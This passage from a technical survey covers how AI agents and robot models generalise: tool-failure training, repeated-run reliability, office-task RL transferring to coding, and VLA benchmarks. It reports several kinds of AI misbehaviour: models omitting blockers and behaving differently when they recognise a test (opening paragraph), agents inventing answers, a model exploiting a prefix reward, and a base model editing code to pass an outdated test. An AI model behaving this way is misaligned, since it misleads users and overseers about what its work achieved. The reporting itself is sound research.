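OpenAI reported a related behaviour in two much stronger models in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the behaviour "blocker deception". According to the card, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, and GPT-6.2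 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. If models report more carefully when they recognise a test, such tests would understate how often they leave out obstacles in ordinary use. It would be a mistake to read the finding as forced completion in a larger model, because it does not identify a cause and leaving out an obstacle is a different failure from inventing a result.

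### Training on disturbed trajectories

As a remedy, Lv and colleagues propose Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, which keeps the SFT loss but replaces 30% of the clean demonstrations with perturbed versions of three kinds.

For altered feedback, a program inserts an unexpected reply after a successful call (for example, that the tool is obsolete), then adds the corrective call. For refusals, it replaces a reply with a fatal error and ends the trajectory with the agent declining to answer. For rewritten tools, a language model paraphrases the tools' names and documentation or adds noise to them. Like DAgger, this adds situations to the training data that a flawless demonstrator never reaches, but the researchers have to think of them in advance, whereas DAgger gets them from the learner's own mistakes.

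The table shows the results after 800 training steps. The first three numeric columns give the change in score relative to the unchanged sandbox, and the last gives the share of fatal-error tasks that the model refused.

| Training data | Familiar name, new meaning | Redirection | Reversed order | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| With altered feedback | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
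| With refusals | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| With rewritten tools | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |
| With all three | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |

Each component mainly fixed the failure it targeted. Training the model to recover from errors hardly taught it to give up when recovery was impossible, and vice versa. With the full mixture, the refusal rate stayed between 97.8% and 99.6% at all four checkpoints. The same model lost only 5% of its score when a reply sent it to another tool, so it had not simply learned to stop whenever something went wrong.

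Rewriting the tools' names and documentation alone cut the loss on reversed order from 28% to about 11%, even though none of the three components reverses anything. The model may have learned to read documentation more closely, or much of the original loss may have come from the new names on the reversed tools. A test that reversed the tools but kept their names would distinguish between these explanations.

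Elsewhere the training disturbances closely resemble the tests. The refusal examples in training contain fatal errors with no alternative tool, as do the test tasks that produced the 99.6% result. Lv and colleagues generated the disturbances without referring to the test set's specific variations, but the broad types are the same. A request with a missing fact would be a harder test of whether the model had learned to recognise impossible tasks in general.

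The proportion of disturbed data mattered somewhat. With 20%, the refusal rate was 90.4%, and the losses in the other three tests were larger than with 30%. With 40%, the refusal rate was 96.4%, and the other losses were slightly larger than with 30%.

Lv and colleagues designed and tested the method for SFT, so it is unclear whether a similar mixture of tasks would stop an RL-trained agent from inventing answers. The tasks in these comparisons are also synthetic, with short factual answers and 12 well-documented tools. This makes the causes easier to isolate, but the percentages may be quite different for an agent handling someone's email.

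### Succeeding every time

Those experiments ran the models at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable next token, so they measure how an agent responds to changed tools but provide almost no evidence about whether it succeeds consistently. Many agents in use sample their output with some randomness, so even a good one can fail on a task it solved before. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tries has a $0.9^8 = 0.43$ chance of succeeding eight times in a row, if the tries are independent.

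Real runs are often not independent, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes. Failures can also be concentrated in certain tasks, as they were for GPT-4o in the simulated shop. An agent that averages 90% can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90, and only repeated runs can show where in that range it falls.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on the same set of cases, in which an agent has to work out why a computer system failed. The share of cases solved in some runs but not all was 32–36% for Luna, depending on the method, and 7–8% for Sol. The share solved at least once (pass@3) was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol, while the share solved in all three runs (pass^3) was roughly 26 to 36 points higher. Sol's main advantage was that it more consistently solved cases Luna could already solve sometimes.

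Inconsistency also makes comparisons between methods unreliable. On Luna, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs, and another scored between 66% and 71%. With only one run each, either agent could have ranked first.

A more capable model is not necessarily more reliable in every sense. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work that divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. That work found capability gains without comparable gains in reliability. The results for Luna and Sol are compatible with this finding because they concern only consistency. An agent could give the same answer in all three runs and still make up an answer whenever a tool broke.

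Other 2026 studies look at more than the average. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k for a whole benchmark does not show which tasks became more or less reliable after a change, and it uses paired statistical tests to find them. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) examines whether an agent calls the same tools in the same order with the same arguments when it repeats a task. The study recorded 1,140 runs across six models and 19 tasks, or ten runs per model and task. Yagubyan proposes a measure from this study as a proxy for reliability when the correct answer is unknown. Agreement is a limited proxy, because an SFT agent that always calls the wrong tool under a familiar name would be perfectly consistent. *GardenBench* (2026) repeats the same prompts on different days, which can also reveal changes in the model behind a commercial service.

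The effect of RL fine-tuning on agents' pass@k and pass^k is harder to establish, but it can be partly inferred from how the two metrics are calculated. GRPO learns only from tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If training raises the success rate on such a task from 50% to 95%, pass@8 rises from 0.996 to almost 1, while pass^8 rises from 0.004 to 0.66. RL should therefore raise pass^k much more than pass@k.

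RL could even lower pass@k. The small planning network that Wang, Shen and colleagues trained with RL ended up producing only one path for each pair of start and goal. If an agent solves a task in 20% of attempts by an unusual method, and RL makes it settle on a more common method that fails on that task, its pass@8 there falls from 0.83 to zero. The results for Luna and Sol match the first of these patterns, with a large gain in pass^3 and a small one in pass@3, but Luna and Sol are different models, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from RL.

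## Training on office work and testing on software engineering

Lv and colleagues' agents practised with 12 tools in one small sandbox. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a much larger model on 363 long office tasks involving many kinds of software. Its scores then rose by 3 to 10 points on all five outside benchmarks they tested, two of which cover programming and command-line work. Xi and colleagues found an average gain of about three points after RL in a single text environment. Training on a broad mixture of tasks may therefore transfer better, although the two studies also differ in model size, training method and tests.

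### The tasks and the two stages of training

The tasks fall into 27 categories, including spreadsheets, slides, calendars, web research and work in a terminal, but none is a software-engineering task. The agent uses the software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and tools. A successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 turns and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. When the agent finishes, a program checks what it has produced, such as the contents of a file, against a list of criteria.

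The task writers aimed for tasks that strong models could not reliably finish. The researchers dropped 27 of the 430 tasks because they relied on rate-limited outside services or did not run the same way every time. They set aside 40 of the rest for testing.

The base model was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token. The researchers trained rank-32 LoRA adapters in two stages. First, they had Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, attempt the 363 training tasks, and used 3,000 of the attempts that scored above 0.9 for SFT. Then they ran RL on the same tasks, with eight attempts per task.

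The RL stage used group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Chujie Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025. It computes advantages within a group, as GRPO does, but clips a single ratio for the whole attempt instead of one per token:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is everything the model wrote and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. If an update makes each of 10,000 tokens 0.1% more likely, the attempt as a whole becomes about 22,000 times more likely, but $s$ is only 1.001. This suits mixture-of-experts models because an update can send a token through different parts of the network, which makes the ratios for single tokens erratic.

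### Partial credit and a reward for effort

The base model rarely finished a whole task. In a diagnostic test with four attempts per task, 16.8% of tasks had at least one full pass. If all the tasks were equally hard, about 31% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The real share would be lower because difficulty varies. With a pass-or-fail reward, most groups would therefore have taught the model nothing.

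Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit instead, so an attempt that met eight of ten criteria earned 0.8. For attempts that met fewer than half the criteria, they also set a minimum reward for effort:

$$r = \max(r_g, e), \qquad e = 0.05\min(n, 6) + 0.05\,c + 0.05\,d.$$

Here $r_g$ is the share of criteria met, $n$ is the number of tool calls, $c$ is 1 if the attempt ended normally, and $d$ is 1 if the agent used several different tools. An attempt that met none of the criteria could thus earn up to 0.40.

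Under this reward, the model earned a nonzero score at least once in four attempts on 82.7% of tasks. This is weak evidence of progress on the tasks, because any single tool call earns 0.05. The minimum also cancels some of the partial credit. Once the model reliably makes six calls with several tools and finishes normally, an attempt that meets none of the criteria scores 0.40, the same as one that meets 40% of them. A group of attempts that all score 0.40 gives no training signal, even though the rewards are nonzero.

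An earlier version gave separate rewards for prefixes, the opening stretches of an attempt. The model learned to do well on the rewarded openings instead of completing the tasks, so the researchers switched to one reward per full attempt. A long attempt has many possible openings and only one ending, which may be why the openings came to dominate. (Other cases of models exploiting a reward come up later.)

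The reported results come from one pass through the tasks. A second and third pass made the model worse, and its output became less varied. Mehta and colleagues suspect overfitting and suggest that more varied tasks would help more than further passes over the same 363 tasks.

### Results on the outside benchmarks

The scores are success rates from single attempts at temperature zero.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Base model | Trained model |
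|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | Same kind of work as in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Function calls | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes issues in real code repositories | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Hard command-line tasks | 44.9% | 47.7% |

Among the outside benchmarks, Toolathlon shows the largest gain, but it is also the closest to the training data. It inspired the training tasks, which reuse some of its tool servers and tool descriptions, and scores on it influenced the choice of base model and teacher. Training used none of its tasks or graders. In an earlier evaluation, the score on its office category rose from 0% to 16.5%. Some of that rise may simply be because the model became more likely to attempt and finish tasks, which the reward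 for effort directly encouraged.

SWE-Bench Pro is a better test of transfer. It has 731 tasks, so the trained model solved about 42 more than the base model. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but treating the two models' results as independent samples puts a rough 95% interval for the gain at 1.5 to 10 points. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to a lucky selection of tasks. The interval does not account for variation between training runs, and there was only one training run.

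The evidence from Terminal-Bench 2 is much weaker. A later revision of that benchmark has 89 tasks, and at that size a gain of 2.8 points is two or three tasks. The office tasks also included some command-line work, so this kind of work was not new to the model.

These are net gains. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper about the same model, counts 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that only the trained model solved. If the counts come from the same runs as the scores, the trained model also failed about 35 tasks that the base model had solved. The counts and scores may not match exactly, since the companion paper lists 12 newly solved held-out office tasks, but the trained model's score on those tasks implies that it solved only 11 in total.

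### More testing and smaller patches

The companion paper compares how the two models worked on all 731 programming tasks:

| Measure | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that read files or search, per run | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Retrieved text the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Lines added, on average | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Files changed that the reference solution also changes | 2.69 | 3.08 |
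| Runs containing a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Runs with a passing test followed by more editing | 5.9% | 12.9% |

A formal test here means a command that starts a standard testing program. The office tasks did not ask for such tests, so the near doubling is the clearest sign that a habit carried over to a new kind of work. About 262 more runs contained a test, but the model solved only 42 more tasks. The figure for added lines is an average, so a few very large patches by the base model could account for much of the difference.

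To see how individual runs differed, Ritchie and colleagues studied 103 tasks that the base model failed and the trained model passed. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for the point where each failed run first went wrong, then checked its reports against the records. They describe the trained model as better at choosing the immediate goal, keeping track of relevant information, holding on to the original requirements during repairs, and verifying the result.

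One programming task, for example, required a parser to preserve line breaks. The base model's code did this at first, but an old test expected the parser to strip a line break, and the model changed its code to pass the test. The trained model identified the test as out of date. In an office task, the base model flagged a statistics course as the wrong level for a student's timetable, then added that course while fixing an overloaded semester. The trained model chose a permitted course and moved another course.

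Such pairs make the four improvements easy to understand, but the selection favours the trained model, because in every pair it succeeds and the base model fails. The roughly 35 tasks where the base model may have succeeded and the trained model failed could show the reverse pattern. The measurements over all 731 tasks do not have this problem, but they do not directly measure how well a model holds on to its requirements.

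### What could explain the transfer

Mehta and colleagues did not test the model after SFT alone, so the improvement could come from either stage. This matters because the teacher, Kimi K2.6, was much better at programming than the student. It scores 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro in the comparison table of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), while the base model scores 20.5% in the office study. The test conditions differ, but with a gap that large, the student could have learned a lot from the teacher. The teacher's 3,000 attempts contained no software-engineering tasks, but they may have contained its habits of checking work and making small, targeted changes. Running the benchmarks on the checkpoint saved after SFT would have shown how much that stage contributed, with little extra work.

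The reward for effort is another possible cause. The model received it for making tool calls and finishing normally, and the researchers did not train a version without it. On BFCL-V4, scores rose by about five points each on agentic and multi-turn tasks but fell slightly in the hallucination category, which tests whether a model refrains from calling a function when none fits. A reward for making calls could plausibly cause that drop.

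The study also lacks a comparison with training on the same amount of programming data, so it does not show that office tasks are an efficient way to improve a programming agent. All the authors work at Surge AI, which sells training data and benefits from evidence that training on small, expert-written collections transfers widely. They do disclose the reward formula, the overlap with Toolathlon and that they did only one training run.

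### Starting from coding tasks

In October 2026 the same group published *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in code repositories and 700 in a terminal. They used only RL, so the model did not learn by imitating a teacher during this training.

The reward was again partial, but with a strict condition and no minimum for effort:

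$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all existing behaviour still works}] \times \text{share of new checks passed}.$$

An agent that passed 3 of 12 new checks earned 0.25. This partial credit mattered for the same reason as before. An agent that passed all 12 but broke one old test earned nothing, so agents could not gain by breaking existing features to add new ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
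|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Several of these gains are uncertain individually, but the average gain pooled over the five independent sets of tasks is 7 points, with an interval of 3 to 11. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of version 3, so the two are not independent. This is stronger statistical evidence than the office study provides, although each rests on a single training run.

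Two of the "before" scores came from public leaderboards. When Mehta and colleagues ran the untrained model on DeepSWE with the same agent software, it scored 26.5%, compared with 31.0% on the leaderboard. Differences in setup and luck can shift a score by several points. They did not run the untrained model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so part of the 14.6-point gain there could come from such differences.

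The changes in behaviour resemble those after office training. In one task with 20 requirements, the untrained model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 checks. The trained model passed all 137. Another task required a decompression program but provided no reference program to test against, so the trained model first wrote a compressor to produce its own test files. On DeepSWE, the median attempt also fell from 150 steps to 98.

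The study shows that coding practice transfers to longer tasks and to unfamiliar agent programs. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon both used agent programs with different tools and prompts from those in training. The study does not test whether coding practice helps with office work, because all six benchmarks consist of programming or command-line tasks, though some of the command-line tasks come from fields such as science and hardware.

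### Training across many synthetic environments

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a more direct comparison of coding practice with general tool use. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an AI agent built 1,827 environments containing 4,417 tasks. It gathered data into a database, wrote tools for using the data, and wrote a task with a solution and a program to check answers. It then made the task harder step by step, adding tools where necessary. One task asks for a three-day trip in which no hotel or restaurant repeats and the price of the second night's hotel sets the budget for meals. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can easily check one.

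The developers then trained an SFT version of the model with RL on these synthetic tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks outside its training, τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. An earlier model whose RL used only search and coding environments showed no improvement on them. This suggests that coding and search practice may not be enough to improve general tool use. However, DeepSeek shows the gains only as curves, and the two models may differ in more than their RL environments.

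Much of the other evidence for this kind of training consists of high scores for finished models. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that learned from more than ten specialist models, each of which had gone through SFT and RL in its own field. The final model learned to match the specialists' token probabilities on text it had generated itself. The developers infer "excellent generalization capability" from its scores of 73.6% on MCPAtlas and 51.8% on Toolathlon. These scores show that the model works outside DeepSeek's own test software, but without a score from before the training, or from a version trained on fewer environments, they can't show which part of the training was responsible.

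The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained in more than 10,000 environments across over 20 domains, with noise gradually added to imitate the imperfections of real tools. The report attributes the model's generalization to the variety of environments. The model scored 88.2% on τ²-Bench, but the recipe also included new training data before RL and the merging of several specialist models, so the score alone doesn't show how much the variety of environments helped.

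Two further studies report improvement closer to the training tasks. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b separately in three domains:

| Domain | Success early in training | Success late in training | Average response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 11% | 43% | 13,000 → 33,000 |
| Web research | 22% | 52% | Under 3,000 → about 40,000 |
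| General tool use | 48% | 55% | 1,000 → over 5,000 |

They used a pass-or-fail reward, which was workable because the model already succeeded fairly often. These scores come from the training runs themselves. Luo and colleagues wanted to show that one piece of training software could serve all three agents, and they did not test any agent in another domain, so the results don't measure transfer between domains.

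*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports steady improvement as the number of synthetic app environments grew from 240 to 969, but the test environments were synthetic too. An agent could improve by learning patterns in how the program generated the apps. *Agent-World* is better evidence that variety helps, because its scores rose with the number of environments on established tool-use benchmarks. Its training also included SFT on 40,000 attempts by a different model, much as the office study relied on Kimi K2.6.

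*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a 2026 position paper, distinguishes between collecting more attempts, writing more tasks within the same rules, and adding environments with new rules. It argues that agents need the last of these to generalize. The office study's 363 tasks covered many tools, but none of its experiments varied the number of tasks or environments, so it doesn't test this claim.

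Outside researchers can't easily run that experiment on the largest collections. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2, LongCat and other models show that synthetic data is central to their RL for agents. The paper adds that the developers have not released the datasets or described in detail how they made them.

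## Robots and game-playing agents in unfamiliar places

The agents in the office and coding studies acted by writing text. A robot arm instead needs numbers many times a second, such as how far to move and turn its gripper. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model fine-tuned to produce those numbers from camera images and an instruction.

Published results on vision-language-action models (VLAs) in unfamiliar places seem to contradict each other. Some models tidy homes that were not in their training data, while others with near-perfect benchmark scores fail when someone moves a bowl.

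### How a language model outputs movement

The simplest method treats movements as words. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 built on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, describes each movement with seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. It divides each number's range into 256 equal steps and gives each step its own token. If the range runs from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.008 wide. A value of 0.30 then falls in step 166, counting from zero, and the robot receives the middle of that step, 0.301. These tokens replace the 256 least-used ones in Llama 2's vocabulary.

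The rounding seldom matters. If −1 and 1 stand for 2 cm backward and forward, one step is 0.16 mm. The limits of the range restrict the model more. They lie at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data, and the model cannot command a movement outside them.

When movements are represented as tokens, SFT and PPO work much as they do for text. The probability of a movement is the product of its seven token probabilities, and OpenVLA writes no chain of thought that could dominate this product, as it did in the work of Zhai and colleagues. However, the SFT loss ignores how far a wrong value is from the demonstrated one. If the demonstrated value lies in step 166, the loss is the same whether the model puts all the remaining probability on step 167 or on step 20.

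Tokens are also slow to generate. π0.5, a model from the US company Physical Intelligence, outputs 18 or 19 numbers 50 times a second to control two arms, a wheeled base and an adjustable torso. At one token per number, that would take at least 900 tokens a second. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) use a compressed token code in the first stage of training. In the second stage, they add an action expert, a smaller set of weights that generates a series of continuous movements at once.

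The action expert learns by flow matching. Training takes a recorded movement $a$, draws random noise $\omega$ and mixes the two:

$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

The network learns to predict the difference $\omega - a$ from this mixture, the camera images and the instruction. To act, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a tenth of the predicted difference ten times. If the noise is −0.90 and the right movement is 0.30, the difference is −1.20, and ten steps of 0.12 lead from −0.90 to 0.30. This method avoids rounding and is fast enough for real-time control. However, the probability of the finished movement is much harder to calculate than with tokens, so the RL algorithm PPO cannot be applied directly.

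### SFT and RL on the same robot arm

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and RL on OpenVLA using a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up one of 16 objects from a table with one of 16 surfaces and put it on a yellow plate. The object and plate started at random positions within a rectangle, and the arm always started in the same pose. At each step the model received the instruction and the current camera image, with no record of earlier steps.

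For SFT, the researchers trained models on up to 64,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that calculates a path to a target. Performance stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations, so they used the model trained on that many in the comparison. They had to delete about a third of the planner's steps, in which the arm hardly moved, because models trained on those steps often got stuck.

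For RL, the researchers used PPO with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. They first trained the model on 140 demonstrations, which halved the RL training it needed but made little difference to its final performance. PPO clearly outperformed GRPO, even when all attempts in a group began from the same state. The researchers suspect that GRPO's advantages become unstable because each movement changes the situation for the next one.

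They then changed one aspect of the task at a time. The table shows success rates averaged over three random seeds, and its last two columns give the share of its score under training conditions that each model lost.

| Test | SFT | RL | Share lost, SFT | Share lost, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 8% | 10% |
| Strong texture over the object, plate and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 29% | 33% |
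| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 35% | 29% |
| Unfamiliar object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 42% | 24% |
| Unfamiliar receptacle instead of the plate | 61.5% | 75.0% | 21% | 20% |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 14% | 5% |
| Object and plate outside the usual area | 56.8% | 80.7% | 27% | 14% |
| Arm in a new starting pose | 33.9% | 79.7% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moved during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63% | 21% |

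Liu and colleagues conclude that RL generalizes much better than SFT when positions change, somewhat better when objects and instructions change, and about equally well when only the appearance changes. "Equally well" refers to the share lost. The RL model succeeded more often in every test, but with changed appearance its lead was 7 to 16 points, and it had already led by 16 in training conditions. (The paper's text calls the two models comparable in training conditions, which does not fit its own table.)

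The researchers suggest that neither method made the model robust to visual variety beyond what was in the training scenes. This is plausible, since an arm that tries different movements still sees the same 16 table surfaces.

RL's advantage with changed objects and instructions was uneven. Both models' scores fell by about a fifth with an unfamiliar receptacle and by about 14% with an extra receptacle on the table as a distraction. RL helped most with unfamiliar objects, but the benefit may have little to do with recognising them. The models grasped these objects at similar rates, 82% of attempts for SFT and 88% for RL, but the SFT model finished the task in only 45% of attempts and the RL model in 71%. In one recorded run, the SFT model kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. It had only the current image to go on, so it had no record of having closed the gripper.

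The large differences between the RL and SFT models appeared when positions changed. During training, the RL model's attempts covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles, while the SFT model's data stayed close to the planner's paths. RL also gave the model practice at recovering from missed grasps. In another example of compounding errors, the SFT model carried on after a miss as if it were holding the object, probably because the planner's demonstrations contained no misses.

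The explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of wider coverage from the effect of learning by reward. Liu and colleagues did not have the planner demonstrate the task from random arm poses, or correct the SFT model's own mistakes as in DAgger. They also did not train an SFT model on the RL model's successful attempts, which is how Hou and colleagues nearly closed a similar gap on reasoning tests. Liu and colleagues' results therefore favour RL over imitation of flawless demonstrations, on one kind of task in one simulator. Imitation of more varied demonstrations might do considerably better.

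### High benchmark scores that depend on fixed positions

Researchers test most new VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks from 2023. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, with the objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. A model can score above 90% by repeating memorised movements. Such models failed almost completely when the researchers moved the objects further or changed the task.

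In one task, a robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers put alphabet soup where the bottle had been, the robot picked up the soup. When they left the spot empty, the gripper closed on air. Changing the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd" hardly affected the robot's movements. In another test, a model could separately put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove, but failed when one instruction asked for both.

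*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change. These are the success rates for five. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that adds a camera on the robot's wrist, and RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with further RL training.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | New arm pose | Reworded | New lighting | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 31.6% |
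| π0, the predecessor of π0.5 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 80.1% | 87.9% | 76.5% |

The main camera could move by up to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance, so a low score does not mean that the model failed after only a small change. The wrist camera helped because it moves with the gripper and keeps a similar close-up view.

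The models still performed fairly well when instructions were reworded, but some did so by ignoring the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed when the instruction was blank. Replacing "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in the instruction reduced success almost to zero, and the model tended to carry out the original task. Lin and colleagues' frozen-prompt hypothesis would explain this if each scene always appeared with the same instruction in training.

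RIPT-VLA complicates the case for RL. It scores within about three points of OpenVLA-OFT in every column, including the one for new arm poses, where RL had helped most in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that RL on ordinary LIBERO tasks began from a model that already succeeded about 97% of the time. Such a model makes few mistakes to learn from and tends to stay on its usual paths. RL seems to widen a robot's experience only when the training tasks make it fail in varied ways.

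Training on more varied demonstrations helped with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from altered scenes, which raised its average success rate on their benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with new arm poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software generated both the training scenes and the tests, so these gains may overstate how well the model would handle changes the researchers had not anticipated.

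Changing how the model encodes movement helped more with new arm poses. In coordinates fixed to the room, the movement needed to reach the same cup has different values if the gripper starts further to the left. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead has the model output movements relative to a local frame inferred from its observations. This model scored 66.0% on Fei and colleagues' benchmark with new arm poses, where the best of their ten models had scored 46.2%. With moved cameras it scored 69.7%, well below the model trained on varied scenes.

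Researchers were still building tests of this kind in late 2026. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), published in November, covers VLAs that generate movement in several ways and compares each model's results with its own performance in undisturbed conditions.

### Trials in homes absent from training

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes that were not in its training data. It put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, in tasks that mostly took two to five minutes. The scores give partial credit, so putting away half the dishes counts as about 50%.

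The most relevant training data was about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 homes. That made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks, images and text from the web, and recordings labelled with subtasks such as "pick up the plate". To act, the model first writes the next subtask and then generates the movements for it.

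To test how the number of homes affected performance, the researchers trained models on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Each model got the same number of distinct training samples, so models trained on more locations did not also have more data. Performance generally improved with more locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

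That result depended on the other data sources. Models trained only on the household data did much worse, even when that data came from the test homes. Leaving out data from the other robots also lowered performance considerably, even though those robots had different bodies or worked in laboratories.

π0.5 still made mistakes. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. When wiping a spill, the robot's own arm could block the camera's view of it, which makes this a partially observed problem for a model with little memory. Physical Intelligence describes the aim of π0.5 as handling new settings, not learning new skills.

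Its successor makes some progress towards new skills. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the company could then train the part of the model that writes subtasks to give those instructions itself. The appliance was not entirely new to the model, since a search of the training data found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from another type of robot.

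π0.7 also folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. Its success rate matched that of expert human operators controlling those arms for the first time. They had an average of 375 hours' experience with remotely controlled robots.

The training data for π0.7 includes attempts of varying quality, each labelled with how fast and how well the robot did the task. At test time, the prompt specifies fast, high-quality work. In this way, supervised training again passed on skills learned through RL. The single model learned from the practice runs of several specialist models that the company had trained with RL, and matched their success rates at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

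*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a clearer measure of success at whole tasks. Helix 2.5, a model from the robot company Figure, completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where it tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Diverse data made a very large difference, but the better robot still failed in 44% of trials. Both companies ran their own tests, and outside researchers have not repeated them.

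Many users still fine-tune models for their own setting. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers train the company's latest models on data from their own robots.

### How both kinds of result can be true

A model trained in LIBERO can succeed by moving to the place where the bottle always stands. Across 100 homes there is no such place, so a model can only reach a low loss by using its cameras to find things. A new home then differs in ways the model has already had to handle.

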